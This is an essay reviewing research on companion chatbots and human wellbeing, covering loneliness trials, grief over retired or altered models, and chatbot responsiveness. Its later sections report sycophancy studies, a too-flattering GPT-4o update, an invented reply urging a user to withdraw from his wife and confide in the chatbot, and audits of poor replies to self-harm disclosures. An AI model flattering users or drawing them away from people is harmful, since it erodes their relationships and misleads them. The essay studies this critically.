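Some research has measured distress more directly than the loneliness experiments did. A meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, combined six studies of stress in adolescents and young adults. Chatbots reduced stress by about 0.4 standard deviations more than various control conditions, a moderate effect that was consistent across the studies. But the review covers chatbots for improving mental health or health habits, which aren't necessarily companions, and an average reduction in stress doesn't show how well people recovered from a particular upset.

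To learn whether a chatbot's comfort relieves distress, researchers would have to follow people after real setbacks, asking how they felt an hour after a chat, whether they slept, and how they felt when they next thought about what had happened. They would also need to compare people who turned to a chatbot with people who turned to someone close to them. Helen was calm enough after her chat to cook dinner. But if she then lay awake at three in the morning, picturing the customers' faces, and reached for the app again, the first chat had eased her humiliation only temporarily.

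## Does relying on a chatbot help people live the rest of their lives?

Suppose instead that Helen slept well after her chat and went back to the pharmacy in the morning. She might ask her manager not to correct her in front of customers again. Or she might avoid him all day and look forward to getting home to the app. The chat comforted her equally in both cases, but only the first looks like effective dependency, because there the comfort left her more able to act.

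If a chatbot can be a secure base, people who rely on it should become more confident and take on things they would otherwise have avoided. They should also find it easier to turn to other people, even though having a chatbot may leave them with less need to. Johnson expects secure people to admit their needs and reach out clearly, and that habit ought to carry over from one relationship to the next.

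Researchers have mostly studied how chatbots affect people's contact with each other. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) set out two possibilities in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* before running a large experiment in France. One is substitution, in which people give a chatbot time and trust they would otherwise have given each other. If AI is simply more convenient than other people, they might stop making the effort with each other. The other is spillover, in which the benefits of talking to a chatbot carry over into the rest of life. If AI helps people cope with their emotions, they might see more of their friends and eat fewer meals alone.

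The app is a substitute if Helen would otherwise have rung her sister, but not if she would have told nobody. Spillover occurs if the chat calms her enough to ring her sister afterwards and tell the story without crying.

A new relationship can replace some of the time people spend in old ones without leaving them worse off. People who fall in love often see less of their friends, and Johnson wouldn't call that ineffective dependency. This substitution becomes a problem when the new relationship does less for someone than the old ones did, so we need to know how people are doing as well as whom they see.

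### Why heavy users can look lonelier

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Its six well-being questions covered matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Users whose main purpose was companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Yet for users in general, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

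According to a news article from Stanford (2026), opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The survey can't show that, because the researchers questioned people only once. They acknowledge that people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, a possibility called reverse causation.

A made-up example shows how misleading it can be. Of 100 people, 50 are lonely and score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while the other 50 score 20. A new chatbot comes out that has no effect on loneliness. Lonely people have more reason to want company, so 40 of them become heavy users, compared with 10 of the others.

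| | Lonely people (score 60) | Other people (score 20) | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40 | 10 | 52 |
| Light users | 10 | 40 | 28 |

Heavy users are 24 points lonelier than light users on average, although the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's score. Now suppose the chatbot lowers every heavy user's loneliness by 5 points. Heavy users still average 47, 19 points more than light users. Anyone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the chatbot makes people lonelier.

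Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers tossed a coin to decide who used the chatbot, each group would contain about 25 lonely people and 25 others, and both would start with an average loneliness score of 40. If the chatbot then lowered its users' loneliness by 5 points, they would average 35 while the other group still averaged 40, and the difference would be the chatbot's effect.

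Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start is easier, but it only partly solves the problem. Suppose two men both score 40 on a loneliness scale in January. In February, one goes through a break-up, his score rises to 60, and he starts chatting with a chatbot for hours every night. The other has an ordinary month. A researcher who compares them in March and adjusts only for their January scores will attribute the effect of the break-up to the chatbot.

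### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The same difficulty affects part of a well-known experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the person liked). They measured loneliness and how much people socialized with family and friends before and after the four weeks. They also measured compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, including distress at being separated from it.

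An earlier version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported some small differences between the assigned groups. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked. But the abstract of the current version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The worrying result was that people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to chat, so someone like the man whose girlfriend left him could produce this result even if the chatbot did him no harm.

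The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the choice between voice and text matters than about whether chatbots help or harm people.

Most participants were also far from relying on the chatbot. They used it for just over five minutes a day on average, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

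### Following people for a year

Another way to investigate reverse causation is to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

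People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, which is the reverse causation in the made-up example. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, so emotional isolation and chatbot use might reinforce each other.

The second finding appeared only when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict a loss of connection. Perhaps chatbots make people feel more isolated without changing their relationships much, or perhaps four months is too short for a broad and stable measure to change. The result from the single question could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

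They also asked about break-ups, moves and other major events. This is a sensible precaution against the problem of the two men, but it can miss smaller changes, such as a friendship that slowly cools, which could easily lead to both more loneliness and more chatting.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up their survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and came to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. People who were heavily engaged a year later spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the chatbots displaced human company.

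That interpretation may be right, but the study provides less support for it than you might expect from a year-long study. The researchers asked only in the second survey how much time people spent with others, so they can't tell whether users had cut down on seeing people during the year or had seen few people all along. After they accounted for chatbot use at the end of the year, use at the beginning did not predict well-being a year later. The crucial links are therefore between answers people gave in the same survey, leaving much the same problem as before. 63% of the original participants didn't return, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to.

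*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a third approach, combining users' own accounts with quasi-experiments on social media data. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups they didn't assign and make the comparison as fair as they can. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* gives the overall conclusion in its title and adds that the effects depend heavily on context. This fits Folk and Dunn's less encouraging result. But even when the groups are carefully matched, people who seek out a companion may differ from people who don't in ways their posts don't show.

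### Experiments with a control group

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants either to chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days or to play word games for the same time. They measured loneliness and what they called social health, which includes a sense of belonging and enjoyment of other people's company. On average, Replika made no significant difference to either.

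The experiment had fewer than about a hundred people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect. It is evidence that three weeks of chatbot companionship doesn't transform people's social lives, for better or worse, but it isn't evidence of much else.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. They consider this a possible cause for concern. But they scored impact by how far each answer was from neutral in either direction, so someone who reported that Replika helped could get the same score as someone who reported that it did harm.

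The French experiment was much larger. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget and colleagues describe asking half of the 12,365 participants to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any AI chatbot they liked. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the people asked to chat were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time in person with friends and family.

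This is the best evidence for substitution. Because the researchers assigned people at random, lonely people's greater interest in chatbots can't explain the difference. Participants found the conversations pleasant, so the experiment also shows that people can enjoy talking to a chatbot without benefiting from it overall.

The effects may still be small. The researchers had planned for about 8,000 people to finish, which they calculated would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. In an experiment that size, a difference can be statistically significant even if hardly anyone would notice it.

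It's also unclear how much of this was due to the AI. The control group had no daily task, while the other group spent part of every day thinking about their feelings and problems. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues had suggested that such conversations might encourage people to dwell on problems rather than solve them. Writing about the same worries in a notebook for a month might have had the same effect. In Li's experiment, for instance, students who chatted with Sam ended up no lonelier than those who kept a journal. Fréget told Osmonbekov, as a guess, that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

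Another problem is that someone who chats because a researcher asked them to isn't relying on the chatbot in Johnson's sense. Helen opened the app because she was shaken and expected it to help. A participant in France might have opened one in a good mood and looked for something personal to say. If attachment to a chatbot forms as slowly as romantic attachment does, 28 days of assigned chats would not produce a bond.

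It is therefore still unclear how a bond with a chatbot affects people. The experiments can show cause and effect, but most of their participants had no such bond. The surveys can't, though they include people who may well have one.

### Two weeks without AI

One way to narrow the gap is to take chatbots away from some of the people who already use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than thirty assistants.

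Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and had more contact with others in person (by 0.18). They didn't work any less. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

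This is surprising because most of these people weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. But even asking for a recipe gives a mother and daughter a reason to talk. An assistant can apparently replace some human contact even when its users aren't attached to it.

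The study also includes the nearest thing to a measure of a secure base. At the follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more autonomous than the others, each by 0.18 standard deviations. This seems like a bad result for chatbots, because taking away a secure base should make people less confident.

This difference may not mean much. It was absent at the end of the two weeks and appeared only after people were free to use AI again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop, but the difference could also be due to chance. Fewer people dropped out of the two-week group than the one-day group during the experiment, which could have made the groups less comparable. Spending two weeks writing her own emails could also make someone feel more competent, regardless of where she turns for comfort.

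One of the earlier tests of Helen's reliance was how she would cope if the app were down. These participants coped well, in that their emotional state was no worse than the other group's. But they had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't bear to be without it would presumably have refused.

Repeating the experiment with devoted users of companion chatbots would be more informative but harder to interpret. If they felt lonelier after two weeks, that might only be separation distress, which people feel over bad bonds as well as good ones. Researchers would need to wait until the distress had passed or reduce use gradually, and avoid cutting anyone off in a crisis.

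### Signs of spillover

Some evidence is more favourable. In the six-week trial that De Freitas cites, students with a wellness chatbot came to feel closer to their university, which is a kind of spillover. But students can feel closer to their university without joining a club or asking a question in a lecture. A wellness chatbot may also encourage students to look for other support in a way that a companion chatbot doesn't.

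Users also describe practising conversations with chatbots, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. Helen could try out what she wants to say to her manager, find that her first version sounds like an accusation, and work out a better one. If she says it to her manager the next day, the app has helped her have a difficult conversation with another person.

It might have done so without being a secure base. Johnson's father was a secure base because she could count on his help, not because he rehearsed her emigration with her. A rehearsal is more like a flight simulator, which makes pilots more capable but isn't something they turn to for comfort. The difference may not matter much for Helen's purposes. But rehearsing only helps if the conversation eventually takes place, and some people might feel so much better after telling the app what they think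 of their manager that they never tell the manager.

The evidence looks better for older adults than for users of Character.AI. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, in a sample from Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. The difference was larger among those with less human connection. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely.

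We should be as careful with these results as with the discouraging ones. People in the Guangzhou survey were questioned only once, and reverse causation can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. An older man who is cheerful and curious may be both less lonely and more willing to try a new gadget. Loneliness fell in the New York programme, but it also fell over a month among Fang and colleagues' participants, and such a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group that has no chatbot.

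Overall, the evidence leans towards substitution. In the two largest randomized experiments comparing AI use with lower use, AI use was associated with more loneliness and less time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano's smaller experiment found no difference, which is compatible with a small effect. But neither large experiment studied people who cared about an AI companion, for whom substitution might be weaker or stronger.

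### Becoming bolder

These researchers measured loneliness, mood, satisfaction and time spent with others, but not whether people became bolder or turned more readily to other people for comfort. Fréget and colleagues came close to measuring the latter when they planned to ask participants whether they had someone to rely on. But a person can have someone to rely on and still not turn to them when upset.

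Researchers could borrow a method from Feeney's work on the dependency paradox. They would ask each participant to name something they wanted to do but were nervous about, such as applying for a better job or seeing a brother they had quarrelled with. Six months later, they would check whether the participant had done it. During those months, participants would keep a short diary of upsetting events, noting whom or what they turned to first and whether they told any person within a day or two.

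If companion chatbots provide a secure base, users should make more progress than a comparison group and tell other people about their troubles at least as often as before. Researchers would still need random assignment to rule out reverse causation. They might recruit people who want a companion chatbot but don't have one, give one to a randomly chosen group, and ask the rest to wait six months.

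Such a study matters because loneliness is a poor measure of boldness. A secure base can make people lonelier for a while by giving them the courage to leave it. It seems unlikely that many of the French participants were dining alone for this reason. But if Johnson had filled in a loneliness questionnaire in her first month in Canada, her father's support would probably have looked harmful.

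## Can a user count on a chatbot to be there?

Johnson's father could give her courage from across an ocean because she was sure he would pay for her ticket home if she needed it. The same offer would have meant much less from a man who forgot his promises. The third question is accessibility, or whether someone can count on reaching the figure they rely on when it matters. The answer for a chatbot may be very different tonight than in five years.

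### At three in the morning

On any given night, a chatbot is clearly easier to reach than almost anyone. If Helen wakes at three in the morning and can't stop thinking about the customers' faces, her sister will be asleep. During the day, her sister may be in a meeting or tired of hearing about the manager. The app answers within seconds and is as patient the fortieth time as the first. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accuse companion apps of exploiting loneliness but acknowledge that users often praise their emotional stability and round-the-clock availability.

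Attachment theory gives good reason to take a chatbot's constant availability seriously. People often need a safe haven at inconvenient times, and some users have nobody to call at any hour. An app's user gets a reply every night, unlike a boy whose father comforts him only on some nights. If accessibility depended only on how often someone answers, a chatbot would do better than any husband or sister.

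But Johnson's tenet is about a predictable connection with a particular, irreplaceable figure. Helen's app could open as quickly as ever but no longer contain the companion she was looking for.

### Mourning a chatbot that still works

Many users have had a company change a chatbot they had grown attached to. De Freitas and three colleagues studied two such occasions in *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026.

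In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering. Users could still open the app and talk after both changes.

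The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about an attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Those who described it as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, perhaps because people use Replika for intimacy. But OpenAI had publicized GPT-5 in advance, while Replika changed without warning, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the kind of relationship.

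De Freitas told Boles that the method detects words rather than clinical conditions, and that people who post on Reddit probably react more strongly than the average user. Different people may also have been posting before and after the update. Contented users have little reason to post, and a bad update can bring many previously silent users to a forum on the same day. The share of negative posts could therefore nearly triple even if the typical user's unhappiness rose far less.

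The surveys in the same paper partly make up for this because the researchers asked users directly. A pet was the only thing Replika users expected to mourn more than their companion. They also rated the companion as closer and more supportive than a close friend. The answers about mourning were predictions about an imagined loss, and people can misjudge how they will feel. But the predictions and the posts have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. The researchers also ran controlled experiments and concluded that a change in the AI's perceived identity causes separation distress.

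Relying on a chatbot is less predictable than relying on a pet. Someone who buys a puppy knows roughly how long dogs live, and no company can change a dog's temperament overnight. Replika's users had no assurance about how long their chatbot would last or whether its personality would stay the same.

### Thirty disruptions

Replika and ChatGPT are the best-known cases, but *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

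| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The service, character or model disappeared | 11 | The companion app Soulmate shut down |
| The company limited how much people could talk, or how much history it kept | 7 | Chai showed some users only their last 14 days of chats |
| The company restricted what people could talk about | 5 | Character.AI stopped romantic conversations with teenagers |
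| A new model ran the same companion | 4 | Character.AI users found their characters repetitive and unlike themselves |
| One way of reaching the companion closed | 2 | SpicyChat disappeared from Apple's App Store |
| The company removed a feature | 1 | Replika lost erotic role-play |

Do and colleagues' list of disruptions shows many ways a user can lose a companion, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a given companion is to last, because they didn't try to find every disruption. The list also shows that a companion may not be available on a given night, since some companies capped the number of messages. Some of Chai's users learned of a new limit only when they reached it mid-conversation.

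When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users organized a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o. In an analysis of the campaign cited by Do and colleagues, Lai found that some users depended on the model for practical purposes, while others regarded it as an irreplaceable companion. Many also objected to having no choice. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but later retired it from ChatGPT for good.

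Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, now has an uncertain future. In late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chat, after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to intense legal and regulatory pressure. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. On December 2 it announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts.

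The sale still needs court approval, with hearings on December 7 and 8. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million accounts and that state regulators are resisting it. For seven weeks, a user who had confided in the same character for years didn't know whether it would exist at Christmas, and that still depends on the judge's decision.

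Do and colleagues also measured how communities reacted to 19 of the disruptions, using about seven million Reddit posts and comments. They compared forums about the affected products with forums the disruptions shouldn't have affected, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as a disruption began, and the language of grief became more intense. Reactions tended to be worse when people lost a way of relating to their companion. On several measures, they also tended to be worse when the company didn't help people with the transition.

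These results may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary change. The study by Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost the companion altogether or were documented as having reacted badly. This rule was meant to leave out trivial updates, but it also partly selected for the distress the study then measured. And 19 events are very few for separating the effects of four risk factors.

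A dependable company may still change its chatbot. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the 30 disruptions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and reversed it within days. Keeping that version forever would have been dependable in a sense, but it might have left users worse off. It is more reasonable to judge a company by whether it gives people notice and helps them through the change.

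### Why unpredictable comfort makes people cling

According to attachment theory, unreliable comfort does harm even when it arrives. A child whose mother comes only sometimes has reason to keep watching for her and to cry harder, because that might bring her this time.

De Freitas suggests that app updates could have a similar effect, making support seem unreliable and leaving users anxiously attached. But a single update after two good years is more like a bereavement than like inconsistent mothering, so we would expect it to cause grief that eventually eases. Anxious attachment seems more likely when a companion repeatedly disappears and returns, or when the user can't tell whether it has gone.

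In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts by people whose relationship with a chatbot had changed or ended. Those who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, by feeding old conversations into a new model or looking for ways around its restrictions. One user kept bringing a companion back using archives of their letters and adventures, but each time she would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted". People who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

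This fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it. The most attached users may be the least willing to believe that a loss is final, in which case their hope is a result of their distress rather than its cause. Researchers could test De Freitas's suggestion by measuring users' attachment anxiety several times a year and checking whether it rises after unannounced updates.

One safety measure may cause this kind of inconsistency by design. Do and colleagues report that ChatGPT began redirecting some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to different models. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it means that users attached to one model can talk to it about everyday things and lose access to it when they are most upset. They might learn to hide their distress to keep talking to that model.

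### People leave too

People also change, leave and die, so nobody would have a safe other if one had to be certain to stay. To compare companion chatbots with people, we can ask who decides on a change or departure, whether there is warning, and whether anyone responds to protest.

Users can lose all or part of their relationship with a companion AI for reasons unrelated to anything they did. Replika's users lost part of theirs because a regulator was worried about children. Families lost Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, because its maker couldn't raise money. By contrast, a husband who leaves has made the decision himself, and his wife can usually ask him why.

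Outsiders can also separate human couples. A government may deport a man, or an army may post him overseas, and nobody would conclude that his wife had been wrong to rely on him. So a company's power to end a user's relationship with a chatbot doesn't show that the relationship was unhealthy, though it makes relying on the chatbot riskier. But unlike a deported husband, who can phone, write and try to get back, a retired chatbot can't do anything to return to its user.

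People don't clearly give more warning of a loss than chatbot companies do. A person can die of a heart attack without warning. Companies usually know about a change before they make it, so they could give more warning than people do, but in 20 of the 30 disruptions they didn't tell users enough beforehand. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

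Advance warning doesn't prevent grief, however. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it shut down, and they could say goodbye. Researcher Jaime Banks, who collected responses from 58 of them around that time, told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief". They knew the chatbot wasn't a real person, but said their feelings about the connection were real. This isn't surprising, since people also grieve when someone dies after a long illness.

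The difference is greatest when the user protests. When Andrew protested at Sarah's withdrawal, he did it badly and drove her further away, but she was the right person to protest to, and in therapy she could learn to hear the fear behind his demands. A user who complains to an altered chatbot may get a sympathetic reply, but the chatbot can't undo the update. The company can, and sometimes does. Luka eventually restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before the change, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a time. But both companies were responding to large numbers of angry customers, and one person with the same complaint would probably have got nowhere.

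In April 2026, five Chinese state agencies tried to give users more of a say by issuing rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect in July and include requirements on notice of termination, copying of data and channels for appeal. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how users on the social network RedNote reacted as several large providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created. Other services kept running with adjustments, so people could ask why theirs hadn't. Some blamed the companies rather than the law, while others argued that the services weren't comparable.

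These users also tried to keep their companions by saving conversations and rebuilding the character elsewhere, but often found that a full record wasn't enough. To seem like the same companion, the new version had to be able to use their shared history, and to express itself and treat them in the familiar way. This is some evidence that users can be attached to a particular companion rather than to chatbots in general, a possibility Shu and colleagues doubted.

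A few people considered running a companion on their own computers, where no company could withdraw it. That takes equipment and skill that most users don't have. But because it is possible, we can attribute most of the unreliability to the business arrangement rather than the technology.

### Endings by design

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint and that a company can discontinue the product. Users may therefore have no reason to end a relationship for years, then lose the companion suddenly.

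Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies deliberately design how relationships with AI companions end, which they say no major companion platform has done. They mocked up screens for an app whose companion is a cloud, because people already know that clouds don't last. When a socially anxious user reaches out to a friend, the app celebrates and invites the user to consider ending the relationship with the companion. On another screen, the companion proposes the ending and tells the user that what they practised will "leave with you, not with me".

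A shared farewell then acknowledges that the companion mattered but makes clear that it wasn't real or a substitute for people. Afterwards, the app reviews what the user has achieved, such as starting conversations or keeping up a friendship, and suggests a new skill to work on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also want apps to mark role-play clearly as fiction and treat it as practice for human relationships. For changes that companies impose, they recommend advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of the chats.

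The case for notice and copies is fairly strong, because they cost little and people who don't want them can ignore them. Some companies have done something similar. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and Moxie's maker released software to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company closed its servers.

The case for planned farewells is weaker. It rests largely on the observation that users who chose to end a relationship seemed to find more closure. But people who choose to leave are often more ready to leave. The paper is also inconsistent, since its summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things as a frequent response to endings that users chose. The screens are only illustrations, and nobody has yet shown that they help grieving users.

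Johnson would probably object, more basically, that a secure base is supposed to remain available as someone becomes more independent. Her father didn't withdraw his offer of a fare home once she had made friends in Canada. If an app responds to a user's first brave phone call by suggesting that they part ways, the user could learn that becoming bolder means losing support, which is the opposite of Feeney's dependency paradox.

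The proposal makes more sense if the app is meant to act like a therapist. Therapists plan for the end of treatment, tell the client well in advance, and often let the client come back after a bad year. An app could do the same, but it would have to make clear from the start that it offered this kind of help.

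## Does a chatbot respond to what the user needs?

The fourth question is about responsiveness, or whether a chatbot can respond to what a user needs when that differs from what the user typed. A couples therapist does this when one partner threatens to leave and the therapist responds to the fear behind the threat.

Chatbots are good at sounding responsive. In the experiment with first-semester students, the chatbot Sam scored higher for empathy than the human partners. But a kind reply can also affect what the user does next, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

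### Comfort and agreement

In an invented exchange, Tom has just learned that he didn't get a promotion. He tells his wife, Priya, who says "Oh no, sorry" without looking up from a work email. He goes upstairs and writes to his companion chatbot that Priya doesn't care about him and that he is going to stop telling her things.

The chatbot might reply, "You deserve someone who really listens. It makes sense to stop opening up to her, and you can always tell me." Or it might reply, "That sounds lonely, today of all days. Does Priya know how much you wanted this job? You could tell her you needed her to stop and listen."

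In both replies, the chatbot is warm and accepts that Tom is hurt. But when it offers itself as a substitute, it also accepts his conclusion that Priya doesn't care and his plan to withdraw from her. When it asks about Priya, it treats the plan as a sign that he wanted her attention, and helps him ask for it. Johnson would surely prefer that reply. She wouldn't object to the validation in it, because emotionally focused therapists constantly validate their clients' feelings without endorsing each partner's theory of what is wrong with the other.

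Encouraging Tom to talk to Priya could still be a mistake. If she had mocked him for years, going back to her for comfort might only hurt him again. A couples therapist can see how Priya reacts when Tom says he is lonely, but the chatbot has only his account, which he wrote while he was angry.

Responsiveness also includes how a partner acts after responding badly, as every partner sometimes does. Johnson used the term "attachment injury" for a betrayal or abandonment at a moment of great need. To repair one, the partner who caused it has to listen to the other's hurt and respond to it. Sam found this difficult with Kate because he kept explaining himself instead.

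Protest may be easier for a chatbot to handle than it was for Sam, because a chatbot has no pride to defend. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. One man wrote that his wife had cheated on him, and the chatbot asked for his name. He angrily told it that it wasn't listening and asked for concrete guidance instead of generic sympathy. The chatbot then gave him more practical suggestions. This is a kind of repair, because his protest got him a better answer. But a husband who learns from a quarrel should do better next time, and we can't tell whether this chatbot would.

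Other conversations show that a chatbot can avoid flattery and still miss what someone needs. One woman's chatbot kept attributing her relationship problems to her own emotional patterns and urging her to change, until she told it that she felt blamed. Another chatbot gave a distressed user the standard advice to see a therapist, which reminded her that she couldn't afford one.

### Sycophancy

Encouraging Tom to stop confiding in Priya would be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

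One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Reddit isn't a moral authority, but the researchers report that the result held when they used other people's judgments instead.

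They then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot took their side. Compared with the rest, these people were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour.

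The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply, either agreeable or disapproving. The agreeable reply reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

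People felt just as right, and were just as willing to make amends, whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Telling them that it came from an AI didn't change this either, although they trusted it less when they thought so. These outcomes seem to depend on which side the reply takes. Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Likewise, the unhelpful reply to Tom gives him no reason to wonder what Priya was thinking.

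The experiments compared the agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants were therefore probably in the right, and a woman who apologizes to a bullying flatmate because a chatbot criticized her is no better off. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, rather than what they did.

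Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can please people while making them less likely to repair their relationships. Participants rated the agreeable replies as higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. If this also happens outside the laboratory, it could be one way chatbots replace human company. Someone who never makes up with his brother, for example, has one fewer person to call and might turn instead to the chatbot that agreed with him.

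Sycophancy is technically avoidable, since the researchers got a chatbot to disagree just by changing how they set it up. But companies train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

### Replies to people in distress

A poor response can do the most harm when someone is in serious trouble. De Freitas cites audits which found that companion apps often respond inappropriately to users who mention depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. He suggests that this could also undermine people's sense that they can rely on the chatbot. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from ending their lives. Both findings can be true, because a product can help some people in a crisis and fail others. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

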